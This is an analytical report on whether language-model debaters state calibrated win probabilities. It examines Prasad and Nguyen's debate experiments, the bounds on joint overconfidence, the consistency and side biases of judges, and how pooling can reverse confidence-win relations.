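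A model answering a user can withdraw a weak answer, but a debater has to keep defending the side the organisers gave it. Its stated win probability may be the only place where it can express doubt, and nothing else in the debate depends on that number. Experimenters could change this by offering the debater either ten tokens if it wins the verdict or a fixed chance, say 60%, of getting ten tokens. A debater that really expects to win 75% of such debates should choose the verdict. Repeating the offer with different fixed chances would show at what chance the debater switches. Because the prize is the same either way, the switching point does not depend on how cautious the debater is, which avoids the main difficulty with bets of variable size.

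### Higher confidence in a model's own text

On the evidence so far, the stated number could be a sincere estimate distorted by a known bias in how models rate their own text. Chat models receive a conversation as alternating turns, with hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this format to show a model the same answer twice, once in the model's own turn, as if it had just given the answer, and once as part of the user's message. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

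Six models with openly available weights were tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, they rated an answer 18 points higher on average if it appeared in their own turn. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed a gap of 11 points.

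The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and many must have been ones the model would never have given. The higher rating therefore came from the text's position in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it appears to have written, as if it must have had good grounds for writing it.

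That inference would be especially misleading in a debate. The organisers assign the sides, so a motion isn't necessarily strong because a model has argued for it. If each debater nevertheless treats its own speeches as a sign that its case is good, both will overrate their chances. This bias could also contribute to escalation, since each debater adds more of its own text every round. It would also explain why the stated probabilities rise less when the model considers how its opponent could win.

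The one model in both studies, Gemma 3 27B, rated MMLU answers 32 points higher when they appeared to be its own, and it also had the steepest rise in the cross-model debates. This may be a coincidence, because the model's result on one task doesn't reliably predict its result on another. Its gap was only about 2 points on school mathematics problems and 3 points on questions about common misconceptions.

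The layout of the debate prompts also matters, because if a debater's earlier speeches appear in a transcript in the user's turn, only its latest speech would benefit from the bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied only questions with objective answers, and they leave open whether the effect extends to more subjective tasks. It may not extend to predicting a judge's verdict on a policy motion, which is very different from rating a multiple-choice answer.

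Even if the bias does carry over, it would probably explain only part of the excess, because the models also overrated answers that came from the user. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method of asking, when the answers appeared in the model's own turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

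Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's, a remedy that would also work as a test for debates. An experimenter could give the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the debater, label the speakers only as Proposition and Opposition, and ask for each side's chance of winning. The copy would have the same abilities and evidence, but no side and no speeches of its own. If its estimate for the Proposition were well below the one the Proposition debater had stated, the difference would measure how much taking part in the debate had raised the number.

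## How overconfidence can be shown without knowing who won

Every debate has one winner, so an analyst can find out whether debaters' stated win probabilities are too high on average without trusting the judge or settling what explains them. Prasad and Nguyen relied on this fact because they did not trust their AI jury's verdicts. It supports their claim that the models were overconfident, but it does not quite support their stronger claim that two debaters who both put their chance of winning above 75% have logically contradicted each other.

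### One win per debate

The 120 appearances in the cross-model debates included exactly 60 wins, so calibrated win probabilities would have averaged about 50%. The average opening estimate of 72.9% was therefore about 23 points too high, regardless of who won each debate.

A stated win probability of 70% counts as 0.7 expected wins. Counted this way, the 120 opening probabilities add up to 87.5 expected wins and the closing probabilities to almost exactly 100, but only 60 wins were available.

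The argument depends on having numbers from both sides of every debate. If an experimenter asked only the stronger model in each pair, an average of 73% could be correct. The argument also depends on the judge always naming a winner, as this jury's rules required. If a judge could declare a draw that counted as a win for neither side, there would be fewer than 60 wins and the debaters would be even more overconfident. Finally, the argument holds only if the stated numbers are probabilities rather than bet sizes.

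People seem to have the same bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. If the study covered both sides of each debate, their average was 15 points too high. But many students must have expected to lose, because their answers had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening estimates in the cross-model debates.

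The overall average shows that the ten models cannot all have won as often as they predicted, but it does not identify the overconfident ones. To match its average opening prediction, each model needed between 8 and 10 wins. Any seven models would have needed at least 62 wins between them, which is more than were available. So at most six models can have won as often as they predicted, and at least four were overconfident. The closing predictions give the same minimum.

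In the self-debates, the argument applies to each model separately. A model that debates itself six times wins six of its twelve appearances, so its stated win probabilities should average 50%. The jury did not judge these debates, but any set of verdicts would have given the same total. By the closing speech, QwQ-32B was overconfident by 38 points, Gemma 3 27B by 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku by 33 and DeepSeek Chat by 12. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 48.8%, about one point too low.

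### When two debaters can both be right to say 75%

Prasad and Nguyen call it "a logical impossibility" for both sides to claim a chance of winning above 75%. (They write 75% or more in their introduction but count only numbers above 75 in their tables.) They would be right if both debaters had the same evidence and made full use of it. Both debaters would then reach the same estimate, such as a 60% chance for the Proposition and 40% for the Opposition. The two sides' stated chances would therefore have to add up to 100%, a requirement called coherence.

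The economist Robert Aumann proved a more general result in 1976. Suppose two rational people start from the same assumptions and then see different evidence. If each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) extends this theorem to people who only partly know each other's probabilities, and works out how far they can disagree.

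The debaters in the main experiment had slightly different evidence, because each knew its own latest speech but not its opponent's when it stated its win probability. Even after the closing speeches, they had only four of the six speeches in common.

A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose every speech is either good or bad, with equal chance and independently of the other side's speech. A good speech beats a bad one, and two equal speeches each win half the time. A debater sees only its own speech. If that speech is good, there is a 50% chance that the opponent's is bad, which means a certain win, and a 50% chance that it is also good, which means an even contest. Its chance of winning is therefore

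0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

By the same reasoning, a debater with a bad speech has a 25% chance. There are four equally likely cases:

| Proposition's speech | Opposition's speech | Proposition states | Opposition states | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 75% | 75% | 150% |
| Good | Bad | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Bad | Good | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Bad | Bad | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Both debaters say 75% in a quarter of debates, yet both are calibrated, because each wins three-quarters of all the debates in which it says 75%. So a single debate with two high numbers does not prove that either debater is overconfident. Their average stated probability is still 50%, because they both say 25% as often as they both say 75%.

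Letting debaters see each other's stated win probabilities made almost no difference to how often both were highly confident. Both sides finished above 75% in 20 of the 60 debates with public numbers and in 21 of the 60 plain self-debates. Public numbers should have made this rarer, because a debater that had said 75% and then read that its opponent had also said 75% should have concluded that both speeches were good and changed its number to 50%.

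### The limit of one third

The model with good and bad speeches is only one way to divide the evidence. Other ways allow calibrated debaters to both be highly confident in the same debate more often, but there is a limit that holds for all of them.

Let *b* be the share of debates in which both sides state 75% or more, and *s* the share in which exactly one side does. A debate of the first kind contributes two high numbers and exactly one win. A debate with one high number contributes at most one win for a confident debater. Calibrated debaters win at least 75% of the time when they state 75% or more, so

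0.75 × (2*b* + *s*) ≤ *b* + *s*.

This simplifies to *b* ≤ *s*/2, so debates with two high numbers can be at most half as common as debates with exactly one. Since *b* and *s* together cannot exceed 1, *b* cannot exceed one third. For a general threshold *t*, the limit on *b* is (1 − *t*)/*t*, which is a quarter of debates at 80% and a ninth at 90%.

Debaters can reach the limit. Suppose the Proposition's speech contains a fatal error in a third of debates, the Opposition's does in another third, and the remaining debates are even, with no fatal error on either side. Only the author of a speech can spot its error before stating a win probability. A debater states 0% if it finds an error in its own speech. If it finds none, its opponent's speech is equally likely to be flawed or sound, so it correctly states 75%. Both sides therefore state 75% in exactly a third of debates, but each also states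 0% in another third.

Burdzy and Pitman (2019) prove an inequality in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* that gives the same limit for two experts with different information. A companion paper, *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019), describes such experts as sharing a worldview, meaning that each would reach the other's conclusion if it had the other's information. The derivation above applies to any two calibrated debaters, because it compares stated numbers only with how often debaters win. It therefore doesn't require a shared worldview, which may seem too much to assume about models from five companies. A model whose different starting assumptions make its numbers wrong on average is not calibrated.

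Burdzy and Pitman also give an upper limit on the average distance between the experts' opinions. In a debate, this is the distance between the sum of the two stated probabilities and 100%, which can average at most 50 points if the debaters are calibrated. The average reaches 50 points when one debater knows the verdict in advance and the other knows nothing. The first states 100% or 0% and the second always states 50%, so the sum is either 150% or 50%. In cross-model debates, the sum after the closing speeches averaged 166.5%, which calibrated debaters could not produce however the evidence was divided between them.

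### What the closing numbers allow

Prasad and Nguyen publish the percentage of debates in which the two closing numbers fell into each combination of three ranges: up to 50%, 51–75% and above 75%. Each condition had sixty debates, so the percentages can be converted into whole debates. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from those counts, assuming that whenever only one side was above 75%, that side won. This is the assumption most favourable to the debaters.

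| Condition | Both above 75% | One above 75% | Neither | Numbers above 75% | Most wins possible | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 37 (61.7%) | 19 | 4 | 93 | 56 | 60% |
| Self-debate | 21 (35.0%) | 20 | 19 | 62 | 41 | 66% |
| Self-debate, public numbers | 20 (33.3%) | 21 | 19 | 61 | 41 | 67% |
| Self-debate, told 50% | 0 (0%) | 3 | 57 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

In 37 cross-model debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%. Calibrated debaters would do this in at most a third of debates, which here is 20. Debaters stated a chance above 75% a total of 93 times, and because only one side can win each debate, they can have won at most 56 of those times, or 60%. Calibrated debaters would be expected to win at least 70.

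The two middle rows exceed the limit by more than they appear to. A third of sixty is 20, but calibrated debaters can only reach one third if at least one side is highly confident in every debate, and in each condition there were 19 debates in which neither side was. More exactly, debates with two high numbers should be at most half as common as debates with one. That would allow about 10 in each condition, and there were twice as many. Even if every doubtful verdict went in their favour, the debaters won no more than about two-thirds of the debates in which they stated more than 75%.

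Debaters whose prompt gave the chance of winning as 50% pass this test easily, but their stated probabilities still averaged 57.1% at the end, so they were not calibrated. The test misses moderate overconfidence because it counts only numbers above 75%.

A bookmaker could turn the excess into a guaranteed profit. Suppose it offered every debater in the cross-model debates a ticket that costs 75 tokens and pays 100 if the debater wins. Debaters that put their chance of winning above 75% would expect to gain, so they should buy. The bookmaker would sell 93 tickets for 6,975 tokens and pay out at most 5,600, making at least 1,375 tokens whatever the verdicts. Against the calibrated debaters with good and bad speeches, the same bookmaker would break even on average. It would gain 50 tokens when both had good speeches but lose 25 when only one did, which happens twice as often. Arieli and colleagues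 prove that, in general, a pattern of beliefs can come from rational use of evidence exactly when no such bookmaker can expect to profit from it.

A more basic sign of overconfidence in the published table is that all 120 closing win estimates in the cross-model debates were above 50%. Across all four conditions, both sides finished above 50% in 210 of the 240 debates, or 87.5%. Prasad and Nguyen give this figure as 61.7%, apparently because they left out the 62 debates in which one side was between 51% and 75% and the other was above 75%.

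None of this shows whether the more confident debater tended to win, a property called discrimination. In 19 cross-model debates, only one side stated a win probability above 75%. If that side won all 19, debaters won 60% of the time when they stated more than 75% and 15% of the time when they stated less. If it lost all 19, those rates were 40% and 85%. The table is consistent with both extremes and everything in between.

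### Why revisions should average zero

A rise in a debater's average confidence between the start and end of its debates can also reveal an error without any verdicts. Suppose a debater gives itself a 70% chance of winning at the start of each of a hundred debates, and wins 70 of them. If its closing estimates are also calibrated, they must average 70% too, because they cover the same debates with the same results. Its confidence can rise to 90% in half of the debates and fall to 50% in the other half, but it cannot rise by ten points on average unless the opening or closing estimates are miscalibrated.

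A good forecast already allows for what the forecaster expects to learn. If a debater can predict that its confidence will rise after its rebuttal, it should state the higher probability beforehand. Either side's rebuttal may still turn out better or worse than expected, but for a calibrated debater the good and bad surprises cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. Burdzy and Pitman note that coherent forecasts have this property whenever they use a growing body of information. A calibrated debater's forecasts would therefore have it even though each debater was always one speech behind on its opponent's case.

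A debater has good reason to become more confident when its opponent's reply is weaker than it expected. So Prasad and Nguyen are not quite right to call the rise from 72.9% to 83.3% "anti-Bayesian" on the grounds that opposing arguments should moderate extreme confidence. As evidence accumulates, calibrated probabilities normally become more extreme, with some moving towards 100% and others towards 0%. The problem is that the cross-model debaters' probabilities rose on average, and none finished at or below 50%.

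A rise in a model's average stated win probability shows that the average was wrong in at least one round, but not which one. Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 67.5% to 88.3% in the cross-model debates, so whatever its win rate was, one of those averages must have been wrong by at least 10.4 points. The win rate for all the debaters together was 50%, so their average was already too high in the opening round and was further off in the closing round.

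The sum of the two sides' stated win probabilities should also have moved closer to 100% as the debaters read more of the same speeches. In the cross-model debates, the average sum instead rose from 145.8% after the openings to 155.3% after the rebuttals and 166.5% after the closings. Private information is a less plausible explanation late in a debate, when the debaters share most of the transcript, yet the excess over 100% was largest then.

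*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to test how models reason. For each question, the researchers compare a model's initial belief with its later revision, then fit a straight line through the results. The score is the slope of that line, which should be zero because a rational reasoner's starting belief does not predict the direction of its next revision. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts 20 points higher, it will on average revise its belief upwards by two points more, or downwards by two points less. The researchers call this tendency belief entrenchment. To measure beliefs, they had a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a number to the belief it expressed.

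They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of prompt on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned alone, step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, the score did not differ significantly from zero in any of 18 combinations. But when they debated scientific papers, it was significantly positive in 11 of 18.

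The clean result for forecasting debates does not contradict the escalation that Prasad and Nguyen found, because the two tests measure different things. If every debater added ten points regardless of where it started, the slope would be exactly zero. Something like this happened in the cross-model debates, where the five models with the highest opening averages rose by about 8 points and the other five by about 12, so starting higher did not lead to a larger rise. To catch this kind of escalation, a researcher also has to report the average revision. He and colleagues also measured belief in an answer, not a debater's expected chance of winning a verdict.

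Their results give some evidence that a test without outcomes can still be informative about accuracy. On the forecasting questions, whose outcomes later became known, combinations with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

### Whether copies have an even chance

Prasad and Nguyen's statement that the win probability in a self-debate "must mathematically be exactly 50%" is true before the organisers assign the sides, and on average over both sides afterwards. It may not be true for a copy that knows which side it has. If a motion is easier to oppose, the copy opposing it has the better chance. Researchers who compare debaters often correct for this. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, has debaters swap sides and averages the win rate over both arrangements, because some answers may be easier to defend.

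One side of a debate can have a large advantage. In a 2025 experiment on debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with varying debaters and side assignments. On average, 84.5% of those verdicts favoured the same answer, compared with about 58% expected for the more frequent answer if the judge had chosen at random. A copy assigned to the favoured answer could reasonably have put its chance of winning far above 50%. The effect may be smaller for the policy motions in the main experiment, which the organisers worded to give both sides a fair case.

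A debater's own views can also affect how persuasive it is. Carro and colleagues first asked each of four models which answer it preferred, and all four were more persuasive when they argued for that answer. Two copies of a model start with the same preference, so in a self-debate one may be arguing for the position it prefers and the other against it.

These advantages could justify a high number from one copy, but not from both. Both debaters know the motion and the sides from the start, so if the Opposition has a 70% chance, the Proposition should state 30%. The average is still 50%, and the limit of one third still holds because its derivation does not assume that the sides are equally strong. Even when the prompt gave each copy's chance as 50%, both copies finished above 50% in 37 of 60 debates.

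The side does affect what counts as a good forecast. A copy that always states 50% is right on average but doesn't take its side into account. The Opposition won about 70% of the cross-model debates. If it would have won the same share of self-debates, a copy that stated 70% as Opposition and 30% as Proposition would have had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for one that always stated 50%.

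## Who decides that a debater has won

The proofs of overconfidence hold for any set of verdicts, because they use only the number of wins. An analyst needs the individual verdicts to check whether a debater wins 70% of the debates in which it states 70%. A stated win probability forecasts what a particular judge or panel will decide, so its accuracy depends partly on how consistent that judge or panel is. If a judge would often name a different winner on a second reading of the same transcript, no debater could justifiably state 95%.

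### The jury of six models

Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges decide the cross-model debates: two copies each of QwQ-32B, DeepSeek Chat and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They chose this panel after testing candidate judges on six sample debates. Some candidates favoured one side, and their agreement with human experts varied.

Prasad and Nguyen removed the stated win probabilities from the transcripts before each judge named a winner and gave a score from 51 to 100. They called this score a confidence level in the prompt but defined it as the margin of victory, with 51 to 69 for a narrow win and 90 or more for a decisive one. The side with the higher total score won. Four votes at the minimum score add up to 204 and two at the maximum add up to 200, so the scores decided the winner only when the six judges split three to three.

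| Judges who dissented | Debates | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 18 |
| One | 11 | 24 |
| Two | 19 | 14 |
| Three (even split) | 7 | 4 |

Based on the published counts in the middle column, two judges agreed in 70% of debates on average. Six judges who each had an independent 18% chance of picking the wrong side would agree equally often, but there would be far more lone dissenters, as the last column shows.

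The difference has two likely explanations. Copies of the same model may have tended to dissent together, in which case the jury had fewer than six independent opinions. Or some debates may have been obvious and others close to coin tosses, which most often split a jury of six four to two.

The two copies of a model did not always agree. If they had, every vote would have been 6–0 or 4–2. In 18 of the 60 debates the number of dissenters was odd, so at least one model must have given opposite verdicts on the same transcript. Prasad and Nguyen mention such inconsistency but don't quantify it.

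QwQ-32B and DeepSeek Chat also debated, in 12 debates each, so in up to 24 of the sixty debates, two of the six judges were copies of one of the debaters. This is a concern because, as Carro and colleagues note, earlier research found that model judges tend to favour their own text.

Prasad and Nguyen give three reasons for not relying on the verdicts: the judges agreed too rarely, they favoured the Opposition without any clear explanation, and there were no expert human verdicts to compare with theirs. The first reason is the weakest, because six judges will often fail to be unanimous even if any two of them usually agree. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), human reviewers of debates agreed with one another 73% to 74% of the time, even with ties counted as agreement. Six independent judges who agreed in pairs 74% of the time would be unanimous in about 37% of debates, and the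 AI jury was unanimous in 38%.

### The Opposition's advantage

The Opposition won 43 of the 60 debates, or 71.7%. Sixty flips of a fair coin would give a result this uneven only about once in a thousand tries. The seven even splits don't explain the imbalance, since the Opposition won at least 36 of the other 53 debates. It is also unlikely that the stronger models happened to be on that side, because each model argued for and against motions about equally often.

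The order of the speeches may have contributed. The judges' prompt lists the Proposition's speech before the Opposition's in every round, so the Opposition's speech apparently always came last, even though both sides wrote at the same time. The motions may also have mattered, because four of the six would impose a new rule, such as a cap on voting rights in social media companies, and a judge inclined against new rules would favour the Opposition. Showing each transcript to the judges in both orders would have helped to separate these explanations.

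A debater that knew only its own side and how often this jury chose each side could have stated a 72% chance of winning as Opposition and 28% as Proposition. Those estimates would have been roughly calibrated, with a C-statistic of 0.72, which looks like good discrimination. Anyone testing whether debaters can tell when they are winning therefore has to compare debates in which they argued the same side.

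The actual debaters did not adjust for their side in this way. All 120 closing estimates were above 50%, including those of the 60 Proposition debaters. They won only 17 debates, so as a group they were overconfident by at least 22 points. If both sides' closing estimates averaged 83%, the Proposition was overconfident by 55 points and the Opposition by 12.

It would be harsh to blame the debaters for all of this, because they were told how "the judge" would weigh a debate but not which models would be judging or that those models favoured one side. They were also told that an unanswered argument counts as conceded, whereas the judges had to assess how strong the argument was in the first place. A debater that saw its opponent ignore a weak argument therefore had reason to expect more credit than the judges would give.

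### How judge error limits a good forecast

Suppose that one side of each debate is better, in the sense that most of a very large pool of similar judges would choose it. A single judge picks the other side with probability *e*. A debater whose chance of being the better side is *b* then wins with probability

*b* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *b*) × *e*.

A debater can win either by being better and getting the right verdict or by being worse and getting the wrong one. If *b*, the probability that the debater is better, is 90% and the judge picks the worse side one time in five, the debater's chance of winning is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 74%.

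| Chance of being the better side | Judge never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 20% | Errs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

If a debater correctly estimated a 90% chance that it was the better debater, and gave 90% as its chance of winning, it would look overconfident by 16 points with the judge in the fourth column. With that judge, a calibrated debater could never state a chance of winning above 80%.

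Judge error can't explain the high average win probabilities that debaters stated in the main experiment, however. It lowers the favourite's chance of winning and raises the underdog's by the same amount, so the two still add up to 100%. But it does make discrimination, a debater's ability to tell wins from losses, harder to detect. If a judge errs 20% of the time, the gap between a debater's average stated probability in wins and in losses shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a study needs nearly three times as many debates to detect it.

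A majority vote errs less often than a single judge. If six independent judges each erred 18% of the time and ties were settled at random, the jury would pick the worse side in about 4% of debates. The real figure for Prasad and Nguyen's jury is probably higher, because copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes.

Judges are also more likely to err when a debate is close. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 on pairs of chatbot answers to which it had given equal scores when rating them separately. When GPT-5 compared the two directly, it picked the better one 66% of the time if they were close in quality and 94% if they were far apart. Prasad and Nguyen matched models with similar records, which favoured close debates, where judges are least reliable.

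A test of calibration needs a judge who is consistent, but not necessarily right, because a debater that knows the judge can predict a consistent bias, unlike random error. For example, if a judge always chose the Opposition, the verdicts would not show who argued better, but a debater that knew this could predict them perfectly and should state a win probability of 100% or 0%, depending on its side.

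The judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of debaters' beliefs usually favoured the same answer to a question whichever models were debating. The researchers suspect this was largely due to the judge's prior beliefs. If so, a debater could have forecast many verdicts by guessing those beliefs.

### Speaking order

When Carro and colleagues had models speak in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. They ran 290 debates for each pair of models, with each model opening half of them, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, all but o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more than chance could explain. One likely reason is that the first speaker cannot reply to the second speaker's final speech.

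Simultaneous writing removes that advantage, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured the effect of reading order when model judges compare two summaries of a text. Four judges saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the steadiest judge, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

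DeepSeek-V3.1 was no more consistent than a judge tossing a coin, who would reverse the verdict half the time. The reversal rates could well be lower for debates, because two opposing cases may be easier to tell apart than two summaries of the same text. But DeepSeek Chat, from the same developer, cast two of the six votes in the main experiment.

### Debates judged by people

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, ran the most thorough human-judged comparison of a model with skilled people. Llama 3.1 405B, a large openly available model from Meta, debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people who didn't know who the debaters were independently chose a winner for each debate and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It did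 better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about as well on convincingness and evidence.

The 51.2% win rate probably counts individual ratings, since it equals 256 of 500 ratings and can't come from 100 majority verdicts. A debater that expects 60% of raters to favour it should put its chance of winning a single rater's vote at 60%, but its chance of winning a majority of five at about 68%. If it expects 70% of raters to favour it, its chance of a majority is about 84%. Both majority figures assume that the raters' votes vary independently. A request for a win probability therefore has to specify whether the debater is forecasting a single vote or the majority verdict.

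Using several raters can also smooth out individual extremes. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared people's scores for debate speeches with those of model judges. The larger models scored human speeches much as people did, but one of them, Qwen-72B, scored some machine-written speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. One explanation the paper offers is that averaging over several people smoothed out extremes in the human scores, whereas each model's scores came from that model alone.

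How often model judges agree with people seems to depend on the debate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), three students each judged 50 debates and agreed with the model judge 81% of the time. But the debaters were the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, so one side was usually much stronger. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, the automated judge agreed with human reviewers 66% of the time when all the debaters were models, and 56% when debates with human participants were included.

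People are not neutral either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge model-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary variation in style probably has a smaller effect.

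### Judges' own probabilities

A judge could also estimate the probability that one side is better, which would give an analyst more information than a verdict alone. To test such estimates, Landesberg asked a model judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B in each of 490 pairs of chatbot answers.

| Average stated probability that A is better | How often A was actually preferred |
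|---|---|
| 17% | 12% |
| 29% | 41% |
| 43% | 53% |
| 69% | 46% |
| 88% | 76% |

The judge's probabilities were informative at the extremes but nearly useless in between. When it gave answer A a 69% chance of being preferred, A was preferred slightly less often than when it gave A a 43% chance. Asking for a probability still worked better than inferring one from how strongly the model favoured writing "A" over "B". In the most confident group, the inferred probabilities averaged 98%, but the judge was right 61% of the time.

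If debate judges are similar, a narrow win is little more than a toss-up. That would cast doubt on the seven verdicts that Prasad and Nguyen's jury settled by adding up scores, especially since the scores described margins of victory and were not meant as probabilities.

Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared six models from three companies with the official annotators of a debating competition. The models assessed single replies and did not pick winners. Models from the same company agreed especially closely, with a correlation of 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

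In one debate about whether the Earth is flat, the system was supposed to challenge the user but argued for the user's own position. The annotators failed its reply on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all of them. On the Quality criterion, all six models scored worse than a baseline that passed every reply.

### An outcome firm enough to test calibration

Belluzzo and colleagues had five independent human raters judge each debate, which comes closest to what a calibration test needs. If each rater had a 15% chance of picking the worse side, which would be consistent with the 74% agreement among human debate reviewers, a majority of five would pick the worse side only about 3% of the time. This assumes that raters make mistakes independently. In practice they would share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Debaters should also swap sides, so that the advantage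 of arguing the easier side isn't mistaken for skill. Where speeches are simultaneous, half the raters should read them in the opposite order.

The best outcome to record is the individual vote. An experimenter could tell the debaters who the raters are and ask each debater how likely a randomly chosen rater is to vote for it. Across the debates in which a calibrated debater says 75%, it would get about 75% of the votes. A three-to-two split would count as a close result.

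A single model judge that reads every transcript several times, in both orders, would be cheaper and might be more consistent. Its verdicts would be stable enough to test whether debaters can predict that model's decisions, but a debater that predicts them well might still fail to predict human judges. A panel of unrelated models would be a reasonable compromise if none of them is also debating.

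Limiting the 2025 verdicts to the 34 debates in which at least five of the six judges agreed would distort the measurement of calibration. Suppose a debater gives itself a 70% chance of winning each of ten debates, and wins five of the six clear ones and two of the four close ones. Its forecasts were right, since it won seven of the ten, but it won 83% of the clear debates and would look underconfident if only those were counted.

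Prasad and Nguyen thought it impractical to have several human experts evaluate each debate. Non-expert raters would be affordable, however. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work. At that rate, five ratings for each of sixty debates would cost about $1,350, plus fees, and more if the transcripts took longer to read. Generating the debates cost about $13.

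## Whether higher confidence goes with winning or losing

An analyst who has verdicts for individual debates can compare them with the stated win probabilities in three ways. Comparing models shows whether those that state higher probabilities on average win more or fewer of their debates. Comparing debates by the same model shows whether it wins more often when it states a higher probability than usual. Comparing the two sides of each debate shows whether the more confident side tends to win.

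Each comparison has a different use. The first can help someone choosing between models judge whether a confident model is likely to be a good one. The second can help someone already using a model judge whether a loss is more likely when its confidence is low. The third can help someone who sees both debaters' private win probabilities before the verdict judge which side is more likely to win.

A search in December 2026 found no figure for any of the three relations in judged debates between models, so this report cannot say whether any of them is positive or inverse. Prasad and Nguyen's paper links to a public repository, and anyone with the records of the sixty cross-model debates could calculate all three in an afternoon. Interpreting them would be harder, because one relation can be positive while another is inverse in the same set of debates.

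### How confidence can predict both winning and losing

Suppose a strong model and a weak one debate each other 100 times. Half of the motions suit the strong model particularly well, and both models' stated win probabilities partly reflect this.

| Motions | Strong model states | Strong model wins | Weak model states | Weak model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that suit the strong model | 70% | 40 (80%) | 75% | 10 (20%) |
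| 50 others | 60% | 30 (60%) | 85% | 20 (40%) |

Each model wins more often when it states a higher win probability. For both, when the stated probability is ten points higher, the win rate is 20 points higher, and the C-statistic is about 0.62. But the weak model states 80% on average and wins 30 of the 100 debates, while the strong model states 65% on average and wins 70. The more confident side loses 70 of the 100 debates because the weak model is more confident than the strong one in every debate.

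When all the appearances are pooled without separating them by model, higher confidence seems to predict losing. The correlation between the four stated win probabilities and the four win rates is about −0.5, and the pooled C-statistic is 0.35. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The correlation between confidence and winning is weaker when calculated from individual appearances than from win rates, because single verdicts vary far more. Across the 200 appearances, each a win or a loss, it is only about −0.22. Correlations that use different units are therefore not directly comparable.

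The pooled relation is the sum of a part that comes from differences between models and a part that comes from differences within each model. Covariance, the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, makes the split exact. The overall averages are 72.5% for the stated number and 0.5 for the win rate. The strong model's average number is 7.5 points below the mean and its win rate is 0.2 above, and the weak model is the mirror image, so the part between models is

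−7.5 × 0.2 = −1.5.

Within each model, the stated number moves five points either side of the model's own average while the win rate moves 0.1 in the same direction. That part is

5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and the total is −1.0. Each model's knowledge of its own chances is in there, but the larger difference between the models hides it.

An analyst can recover it by subtracting each model's average from its stated numbers. On the motions that suit the strong model, its number is five points above its average and the weak model's is five points below. On the other motions, the reverse is true. The side above its average wins 40 debates on the first group of motions and 20 on the second, or 60 out of 100.

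Always picking the less confident side would do even better in this example, with 70 correct guesses, but only because the less confident side is always the strong model. In a debate between two copies of the same model, this rule would do worse than a coin toss if the copies' stated probabilities were at all informative.

Pooling can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if debaters can tell when they are winning. If the strong model always stated 80% and the weak one always stated 60%, with the same 70 and 30 wins, the pooled C-statistic would be 0.70, even though each model stated the same probability whether it won or lost.

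### When the two numbers come from different evidence

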